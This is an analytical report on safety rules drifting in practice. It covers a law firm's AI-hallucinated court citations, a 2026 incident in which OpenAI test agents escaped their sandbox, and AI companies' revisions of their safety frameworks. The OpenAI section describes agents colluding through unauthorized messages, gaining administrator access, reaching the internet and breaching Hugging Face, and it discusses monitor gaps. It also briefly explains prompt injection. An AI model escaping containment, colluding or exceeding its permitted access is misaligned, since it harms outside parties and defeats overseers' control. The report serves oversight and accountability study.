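Lawyers support their requests to a court by citing statutes and earlier decisions. As in software teams, a second person should check the work, looking up each citation before the firm files the document. On April 18, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), one of the leading firms in the United States, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn of the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan to admit that its checks had failed. A motion it had filed nine days earlier contained AI "hallucinations", which are false citations, quotations or sources produced by an AI tool.

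### What the firm told the judge

The firm represented liquidators whom a court in the British Virgin Islands had put in charge of Prince Global Holdings and 29 related companies. US prosecutors accuse the group's chairman of using forced labor to run scam compounds in Cambodia. The liquidators wanted emergency powers in the United States, including the power to demand documents, until Glenn decided whether to recognize the foreign proceedings.

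Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented opponents of the motion, found the errors and alerted Sullivan & Cromwell. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of the problem on a Thursday evening. He called Boies Schiller on Friday to thank them and apologize. On Saturday he wrote to the judge and promised a corrected motion the same day.

The letter has an attached schedule of 42 corrections, some of which cover more than one mistake. Half concern the motion, which misquoted some decisions and gave the wrong volume, page or year for others. One correction removes a passage that quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without first hearing the other side. The opponents had already objected that this is not in the Code. Other corrections are trivial, such as changes to capital letters in a quotation. The firm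 thought people had caused some of the motion's errors, wholly or partly, but it did not mark which ones.

The other 21 entries concern five other filings in the same case. The firm described nearly all of these errors as clerical or non-substantive and did not believe that AI had caused them, but it did not explain how it could tell. One declaration, for example, gave the right main titles but the wrong subtitles for two reports on scam compounds, one by the United Nations human rights office and one by Amnesty International. Either an AI tool or a person working from memory could easily make that mistake.

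### The written safeguards

Sullivan & Cromwell required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI tools, and the firm tracked and verified that they did. The training warned about invented cases and inaccurate quotations, and told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Lawyers who failed to verify AI output independently violated firm policy. The firm's manual also required them to check every answer and citation they received from an AI program, including for minor errors.

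The firm had separate policies and training for reviewing legal citations, which applied whether or not anyone had used AI. According to the legal news site Above the Law (2026), a junior lawyer should print the cited cases and check them meticulously, and a mid-level lawyer should then repeat the whole process.

The firm admitted that lawyers had not followed the AI policies and that the citation review "did not identify" the false citations. The second statement could mean that a reviewer looked up every case and missed the errors, that someone checked only a few, or that nobody did the review. In its letter, the firm did not name the AI tool or describe who checked what.

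Completed training is weak evidence that people follow it. The firm's records could show that a lawyer had finished both modules, but not whether the lawyer then checked citations. Uber's test drivers had also heard about the phone ban in their first week of training. Training can rule out ignorance as an excuse, but someone still has to look at the work to know whether people follow the rule.

### Why two checks can be weaker than they look

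Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's draft filings contain 100 false citations and a careful reviewer catches 90 percent of them. If a second reviewer is just as careful and misses errors for unrelated reasons, that person will catch nine of the remaining ten, and only one will reach a court.

Suppose each reviewer relaxes because of the other. The first hurries, knowing a colleague will look again, and catches 70 of the 100 false citations. The second assumes the first has done the tedious part, looks up only a sample, and catches half of the remaining 30. Both can sign the file honestly believing the firm checks everything twice, yet 15 false citations reach a court, more than the ten that one careful reviewer working alone would have missed.

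Even diligent reviewers can miss the same errors if they check in the same way. If two reviewers confirm only that a case exists, both will approve a real case with a false quotation. Time pressure can affect both at once, and they may share a faulty tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI tools built for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Newer tools may do better, but the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court rulings on such errors lists a LexisNexis or CoCounsel product, both made for lawyers, as the AI tool in three rulings from two days in late April 2026.

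A Delaware case shows that an extra lawyer's name on a document may add little protection against errors. Out-of-town lawyers often need a local lawyer to file for them. The local lawyer in this case said he had received the brief at the last minute, so he apparently had little time to find the citation errors, but he took responsibility for them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had violated professional rules, but fined the other two and not the local lawyer.

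It is not known whether Sullivan & Cromwell's reviewers relied on each other in this way. Lawyers at Boies Schiller, who had no reason to trust the motion and a strong interest in finding fault with it, caught the errors that the firm's own review missed. Opponents cannot always provide this protection. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion asked for some relief ex parte, and when a judge grants such a request at once, the other side can find errors only afterwards. Opponents may also be using AI carelessly. In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case for relying on it (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases*).

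A firm can make its second check more independent by giving the reviewer a copy without the first reviewer's marks. It can also split the work so that one person confirms that each case exists and the other compares every quotation with the original. Software can do some of this work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that compare citations with court records.

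### One breach and three explanations

The letter makes clear that the firm had a written rule, so the answer to the first of this report's four questions is yes. The answer to the fourth is probably also yes, because there is no sign that the firm had decided to change the rule. Nobody outside the firm knows whether lawyers repeatedly departed from the rule or whether their colleagues regarded this as ordinary.

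The firm reviewed its other filings in the Prince case and found no AI-related errors. This is weak evidence that lawyers had checked them, because the lawyers may not have used AI, or its output may have been correct. The mistakes in the five other filings, though not attributed to AI, suggest that the general citation review missed errors in more than one document. However, all the filings were in one case and probably had the same team and deadline, so they do not show a habit across the firm.

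The known facts fit gradual drift. Lawyers might have checked every citation when they first got the tools, found few errors, and checked fewer over time. They may also have been under pressure from clients. According to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*, a federal judge in Connecticut urged lawyers in June 2026 to resist clients who insist on AI for research.

The facts fit a single lapse as well as they fit gradual drift. The firm called its motion an emergency, and the opponents pointed out that the firm had filed it about a week before the liquidators' authority might expire. The firm did not blame the deadline in its letter, but a team that normally checked every citation could have skipped the checks once because of it.

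It is also possible that many lawyers never followed the rule. Checking every answer from an AI program takes much of the time that the program saves, so the rule may have been unrealistic from the start. If so, there was no drift, because practice had never matched the procedure.

The single-lapse explanation requires the fewest assumptions, but anyone with access to the firm's records could test all three. Law firms usually record their lawyers' time in detail for billing, and legal databases can log which decisions a user opens.

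| Evidence from earlier AI-assisted filings | Gradual drift | Single lapse | Rule never practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking citations | Falls over months | Stays steady until this motion | Is low from the start |
| Cited decisions that someone opened before filing | Become a smaller share | Are nearly all of them, except in this motion | Are a small share from the start |
| What colleagues taught new lawyers | Checking less had become normal | To check everything | The rule existed only on paper |

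Given Dekker's warning about hindsight, the firm would need to include filings that nobody complained about. It should also compare emergency filings with routine ones. Outsiders could look up the citations in a sample of the firm's public filings over several years. That would measure how many errors reached the courts, but not how much checking the lawyers did, because a better AI tool would reduce the errors even if they had stopped checking.

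### The wider count of invented citations

The best-known statistics on the problem have the same difficulty. Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real issue in court. It generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so it would normally omit errors that nobody notices or that a lawyer corrects before a ruling mentions them.

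The database of AI hallucinations in legal filings held 712 decisions near the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,333 entries when the Sullivan & Cromwell story broke, compared with around 90 a year earlier (Mukunda, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most entries involve people representing themselves, who have no firm policy to depart from.

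The quarterly numbers have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Lawyers do not seem to be using AI less. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used it at work, up from 80 percent in 2025. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, the decline is little evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully. Automation complacency could even be leading them to check less.

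Richards Layton & Finger, another established firm, has had the same problem. The firm and one of its attorneys apologized to the Delaware Court of Chancery in July 2026 for a filing with AI errors and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

### How courts have responded

Glenn granted the corrected motion on April 23. His *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* does not mention the AI errors or penalize the firm for them. Sullivan & Cromwell and Dietderich still represented the liquidators when the court later issued its *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings*. The firm had told Glenn it was considering whether to strengthen its training and review, but did not commit to any change.

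The firm's quick admission may have helped, because other lawyers have made matters worse after being caught. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case called *Flycatcher*, in which a lawyer gave more false citations when ordered by the court to explain earlier ones. He also argued that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a corrected brief in 2026 that contained more invented cases.

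Penalties vary widely. In the rulings that Charlotin lists for late April and early May 2026, people representing themselves usually received a warning, while lawyers often had to pay a fine or take a course. Fines were commonly between $1,000 and $2,500, but the Alabama Supreme Court ordered one lawyer to pay $17,200, restricted the lawyer's filings and referred the matter to the bar. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where, according to Charlotin's list, both the prosecutor and the judge had used AI, so even a judge's review may not be independent of the lawyers' mistakes.

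Some courts have also begun to reward opponents who find errors. A federal judge in New York ended a case by ruling against a lawyer's side over false citations, and in October 2026 ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such payments give opponents more reason to check citations.

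Other courts are asking for assurances in advance. According to the UNC Law Library, a 2026 change to one state's court rules requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". In May, a federal court in Maine ordered a lawyer to take further training and required firm procedures and a certification. Sullivan & Cromwell already had training and procedures when it filed its motion. A certification adds a named person who must vouch for the citations, but it can become a formality if that person signs because a colleague has already looked. Courts could instead require lawyers to attach the page they are quoting. Someone would then have to open the decision, and the judge could check the quotation against the page.

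## Early warnings at OpenAI before the July 2026 security incident

Outsiders were the first to notice the harm when tests went wrong at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, just as opposing lawyers had alerted Sullivan & Cromwell to its false citations. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their permitted environment and reached other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI took four more days to find evidence that its own agents were involved, although in late May one of its teams had seen agents getting around their restrictions.

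### Who knew what, and when

The sequence below comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and its shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent taking part in an unauthorized exchange of messages between agents, and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI does not say. |
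| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about probing of the internal network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the agents' messages. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents knocked out an internal software service. Responders found evidence of unauthorized administrator access to it. | They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls and told its vendor about the flaw. |
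| July 7 | The leaders of that response did not know of the messages or did not see why they mattered. | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the attack. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. |
| July 19–20 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving internal credentials. | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they linked the activity to Hugging Face. |
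| July 21 | OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. | It disclosed this publicly. |

OpenAI made the final connection between its agents and the attack on Hugging Face partly by chance. On July 20 its responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this a favourite detail. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had brought in the FBI by the time OpenAI made contact.

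### Why nobody put the warnings together

OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards on its public products, so that the results would show what a model could do. Isolation from the internet was therefore one of the main protections for everyone else. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May had evidence that this isolation could fail. The people running the cybersecurity tests needed to know that, but OpenAI does not say whether they knew.

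Structural secrecy, which Vaughan found at NASA, is a plausible explanation. The best support for it is OpenAI's statement that the leaders of the July 5 response were unaware of the agents' messages or of their significance, even though other responders had found the messages eight days earlier.

OpenAI also says that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer who sees odd network traffic will probably ask which systems it reached and how to block it. A researcher who studies whether models do what their developers intend might ask why agents that were supposed to work separately had started cooperating. The researcher's question gives a much stronger reason to stop a test, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone asked it before the tests resumed.

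OpenAI also does not say which team made the May observation, whom that team told, or whether anyone passed the June finding to the people who handled the July outage. If the May team reported what it saw and a manager dismissed the report, the cause would be a bad decision rather than structural secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no reasoning from any OpenAI employee. This is the biggest gap for anyone trying to understand these decisions.

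According to OpenAI's later account, it cleared the agents' messages only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, after OpenAI executives spoke at a security conference in August, that the company discovered the messages in early July and shut the exchange down. The later account is more believable because it followed a longer investigation and makes the company look worse.

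### Fixing the service and restarting the test

Agents had held administrator access to the internal service since June 26, but OpenAI learned this only after the service stopped working. The outage prompted the internal investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). An outage is hard to ignore because people who need the service complain, but no one complains in this way when agents break a rule without disrupting anyone's work.

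The responders opened a security incident over the outage, recognized how serious the unauthorized access was and reported the flaw to the vendor within about a day. But all the measures that OpenAI describes from those two days concerned the service's credentials, its weak points and the requests it would accept. OpenAI describes no change to the models or to how closely anyone watched them. The tests restarted on July 7, and early on July 8 agents reached the internet again by another route.

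NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they blamed the first O-ring damage on holes in the putty. In both cases people repaired a real fault and took the repair as a reason to continue. Closing one route helps little if the agents will look for another, and the May and June observations suggested that they would.

The June 27 decision is harder to explain. The agents' assigned task was to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so an alert about probing may have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI also describes cheating by agents as a common problem in training and testing, mostly in the form of simple shortcuts. Staff used to minor cheating might have taken the alert for more of the same, much as shuttle engineers expected some damage after every flight. These explanations are inferences, because OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons.

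### How many alerts were harmless?

Whether the decision to continue was reckless depends on how often similar alerts had proved harmless, which OpenAI's account doesn't report. If security tests had set off 200 alerts a month about network probing and 199 had been harmless, staff who stopped the test every time would soon have faced complaints from everyone waiting for results. Letting the test run would be much harder to defend if there had been only two or three such alerts a month.

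However, the on-call staff had more than an alert, because responders had already investigated and found that agents were exchanging messages and using an internal service to move through the network. The relevant measure is therefore how often tests continued after an investigation found something like this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, wants investigators to have enough access to training data to count similar incidents, according to The Decoder.

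OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert also might not have helped. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, responders received an alert, correctly traced it to the test, and let the test continue.

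OpenAI accepted slightly different degrees of blame in the two documents it published on August 26. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the companion piece that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for the restart on July 7. By then OpenAI had evidence from May, June and July that agents were defeating its controls, and it did not need to know what would happen later to ask for a longer pause.

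### Drift, a decision or a missing rule

OpenAI deliberately ran these tests without its usual software for blocking dangerous requests, because that software would have hidden what the models could do. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since a monitor that only watches and raises alerts need not change a model's score. Yet OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these tests. The company says it had mainly used them on internal coding agents rather than on research work. If so, the monitors were missing because OpenAI had never used them on these tests, not because an existing practice had lapsed.

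The on-call staff may also have had no rule to depart from. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it started adding a procedure for misaligned behavior (behavior that conflicts with what the developers intended) only after the incident. It is now defining which behaviors staff must report, which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve a restart. The company describes these rules as "clearer", so vaguer ones may have existed before. Outsiders cannot tell whether the June decision broke the old plan without seeing it.

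Normalization of deviance fits somewhat better than practical drift. OpenAI's standard required these agents to have no contact with one another and no open route to the internet. The agents violated it repeatedly, with no visible harm for several weeks, and staff let the work continue. But Vaughan had years of records showing how engineers came to see the damage as acceptable, while the public evidence about OpenAI consists of a few dates and decisions. It does not show whether staff had come to regard the violations as normal or did not know how many there had been.

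Some of the evidence points to a choice by management. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but its report that no extra protections followed relies on the employees' account.

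OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times story.

If the Times is right, structural secrecy cannot explain why the tests lacked monitoring, because people with the authority to act had heard the concern. Structural secrecy could still explain why the specific signs in May and June had so little effect. The executives' reported answer matches the pressure in Rasmussen's model.

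According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people said that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Those concerns were about security in general rather than the testing of models. They are a reason to doubt that OpenAI once had strict habits and slowly lost them, because a young company that grows very fast may never have had such habits.

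### What OpenAI changed

By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all work with the model mainly responsible for the incident. It later paused reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes the company as saying it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

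OpenAI also set two separate 30-minute limits. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. It also expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The second limit is the more important change because it reverses the default when people are unsure. A severe alert should now stop the work unless someone can show that it is harmless, whereas in June the test kept running unless someone concluded that it had to stop. This also protects on-call staff, who no longer need to prove a danger is real before interrupting colleagues with a deadline. But the limit applies only to alerts rated severe. If the new rules had rated the June alert as moderate, the same thing could have happened again.

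The third change is a more centralized incident response, with named teams and clear authority to stop and restart tests. This addresses the separation between the people who saw the warning signs in May, June and July. Much of it was still a plan in August, when OpenAI wrote that it was "developing" severity levels and tools for shutting tests down quickly.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports OpenAI's estimate that the new monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools. Researchers who are short of computing power will have a continuing reason to ask for exceptions, and a long period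 without incidents would make those requests seem reasonable.

A published rule is weak evidence that staff are following it, as the Sullivan & Cromwell case showed. OpenAI could publish better evidence from its own records:

- the share of tests that ran with monitoring, and the number of exceptions it granted
- how long staff took to respond to severe alerts, including at night and in the weeks before a release
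- how often they paused the work, and how often they declared a false alarm
- who approved each restart, and whether that person had seen all the earlier alerts about the same model

The alerts dismissed as false alarms deserve the closest look, because staff who want to avoid a pause can declare an alert harmless after 29 minutes and still be recorded as meeting the limit. Many decisions just before the deadline would suggest that the rule was becoming a formality. OpenAI could have a second team reinvestigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts without knowing the first team's conclusion. This would also help estimate how many alerts are harmless, a figure that is currently missing.

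### Outside investigators and other companies

The main outside investigation did not examine most of the decisions described here. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers June 26 to July 13 and concentrates on what the models did. The May observation and OpenAI's response after July 13 fall outside those dates. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

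Officials may eventually learn more because they can compel companies to hand over documents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve its records, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The most useful documents would be the old incident plan, the messages the May team sent, and the on-call notes from June 27.

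In early October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they repeatedly violated its rules on sensitive information. The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, the dispute could weaken the new procedures, which rely partly on employees to report what they see, because the three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

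Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. SecurityWeek links those incidents to tests run by Irregular, an AI security firm. According to 杨's summary, the Times story also names Google and says that the attacks took place without the companies' knowledge.

These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI's own habits explain the whole problem. Several companies may have underestimated how quickly models would become able to escape from test environments, which would be a failure to update the tests rather than drift. An outside testing firm also adds a boundary between organizations, because the laboratory may assume that the firm is watching the agents while the firm assumes that the laboratory would notice anything unusual. The fighter pilots and radar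 crews over Iraq relied on each other in a similar way.

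## Safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI began rewriting its internal rules for handling alerts. AI companies can also rewrite the rules they publish. In a safety framework, a company states which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind soon adopted a similar framework.

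Most of these documents rely on conditional promises. For example, Anthropic promises that if a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, the company will filter out dangerous requests and guard the model more closely against theft. Anthropic makes this promise before it has such a model, when the promise doesn't yet require it to do anything.

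In most of the earlier cases, the people who departed from a rule had no power to change it. A lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell could skip the citation check but could not rewrite the firm's manual. An AI company can both depart from its safety framework and rewrite it. If its practice falls short of the framework, it can improve the practice or lower the standard, and either way a later check for broken rules will find none. By the four questions used in this report, a published revision is an open change rather than practical drift, however much it weakens the rule, but the company's reasons for making it are still worth examining.

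### Pressure on the standard itself

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI companies are prone to letting their standards slip. They compare these companies with the organizations behind three disasters: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in the earlier cases and think all four now operate together in AI development.

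Competition creates production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous. Past success gives false assurance, as each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers and the executives who decide on releases work in separate parts of a company, so a worrying test result may reach the executives late or have little influence on their decision.

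The fourth mechanism, weakened independent oversight, is the most relevant to safety frameworks. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which was supposed to oversee the company. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where companies define the dangerous thresholds, run the tests and decide what the results mean. Few outsiders have the expertise to challenge them, because people mostly acquire it by building the models.

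*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length from a December 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who makes a related argument about AI products. Rehberger is concerned that companies sell agents whose weaknesses they already know. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email, and the model obeys them. Vendors still let the model's output trigger important actions, and Rehberger thinks they relax human oversight over time because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

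That is a clear example of false assurance, but it isn't necessarily drift from a rule, since a vendor may never have written down how far to trust a model. A period without incidents can also mean that few attackers have tried.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". They chose only disasters, so Dekker's warning about hindsight applies. They also concede that researchers' resignations and repeated policy revisions could come from companies learning under difficult conditions rather than normalizing deviance. To tell which is happening, they propose looking at what prompts the revisions. These should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, but follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive over time if it is normalizing deviance.

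### Four revisions and the reasons for them

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough of their old and new rules to try this test on a small scale.

| Revision | Earlier rule | Later rule | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test models at three-month intervals | Test at six-month intervals | Frequent deadlines led to rushed, weaker tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release no model above "medium" risk | Require safeguards for more dangerous models, and possibly loosen them if a rival releases a comparable model | Sharper focus on the worst risks and clearer requirements |
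| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the dangers in question |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind the models | Promise to delay only in situations that depend on competitors | Pausing alone could leave less careful companies in front |

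The most important revision to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came in February 2026. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0 (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

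Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, and it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or until it loses the lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must match them before going ahead. Neither promise applies if even one competitor without strong safety measures is close behind. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause anyway, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so.

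Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

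The ambiguity is new safety information and a good reason to change how the company judges its thresholds, but not to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic had been handling doubtful cases by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and could have continued. Competition better explains why it dropped the promise. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation had led to the decision.

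Under the test proposed by Barkett and colleagues, this looks more like normalization than learning. But the test has a weakness, because it treats competitors' moves and safety information as separate. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, so the world may become less safe if a careful company stops while careless ones continue. If that is right, a rival's conduct is itself information about safety. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its products, and any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

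"Normalization" is also a doubtful description because Vaughan's engineers came to believe that the damaged joint was safe enough, whereas Anthropic has promised to say openly when it thinks its models pose a serious risk in absolute terms. The promise applies even if Anthropic goes ahead because other companies' models pose similar risks. If it keeps the promise, it will be making a conscious trade-off that people who disagree can at least see.

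Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the change broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now regard every such promise by an AI company as worthless. Anthropic replies that it always described the policy as a living document. That is true, and it entitled Anthropic to revise the policy, but anyone who had relied on the pause still lost something they had reason to expect.

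### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the conditions for releasing a dangerous model. It had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends safeguards.

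The revision also added a clause under which OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the clause, and the required announcement would help outsiders notice its use. Still, Barkett and colleagues expect this kind of provision under normalization, because a competitor's release triggers it.

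OpenAI explained the revision as a whole differently in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describing a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, found the new framework better organized than the old one and welcomed its attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. But it concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

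In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified each clause of the framework as allowing, encouraging, requesting or demanding an action. They found clauses that request action but none that demand it. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources, and may reject its advice or act without consulting it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

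Coggins and colleagues' analysis of who holds power is useful because it shows that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the safety group without breaking the framework. Other parts are less convincing. They argue that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "nothing more than a PDF file", but the same is true of most company policies, including ones that people obey. They also criticize OpenAI for prioritizing only three of 24 categories of AI risk. But the 24 include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a document about mass casualties was never meant to cover, and OpenAI tests for some of the others elsewhere.

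### Rules that change when they begin to apply

Anthropic's two smaller revisions fit neither side of the test very well. In October 2024 the company disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy, on a page where Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of revisions:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was necessary.
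- Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy described.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. In response to the omitted techniques, it began tracking such gaps systematically. For the other three, it changed the text, doubling the testing interval, clarifying the ambiguous wording and replacing the specific margin with a more general requirement.

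These changes may well have been sensible. A three-day delay that produces better tests is hardly dangerous, and a team that must report every three months may have no time to improve its methods. Anthropic also disclosed the lapses voluntarily, which is a good sign, since nobody outside the company would have known about the missed deadline. But a company that fixes bad rules would look much like one that excuses its own lapses. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know whether Anthropic had doubts about the three-month interval before it missed the deadline.

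The change to the security standard raises a similar question about timing, because Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in May 2025, the same month it first applied it to a model. The change excluded more insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand. Anthropic had plausible safety reasons for this. It thought that anyone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one.

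A company makes this kind of revision because the date is approaching when an old promise will become hard to keep, rather than because of a discovery about danger or a competitor's release. Barkett and colleagues' test would be more informative if it included this third possibility, which researchers could check by comparing the date of each revision with the date when the old rule would first have applied.

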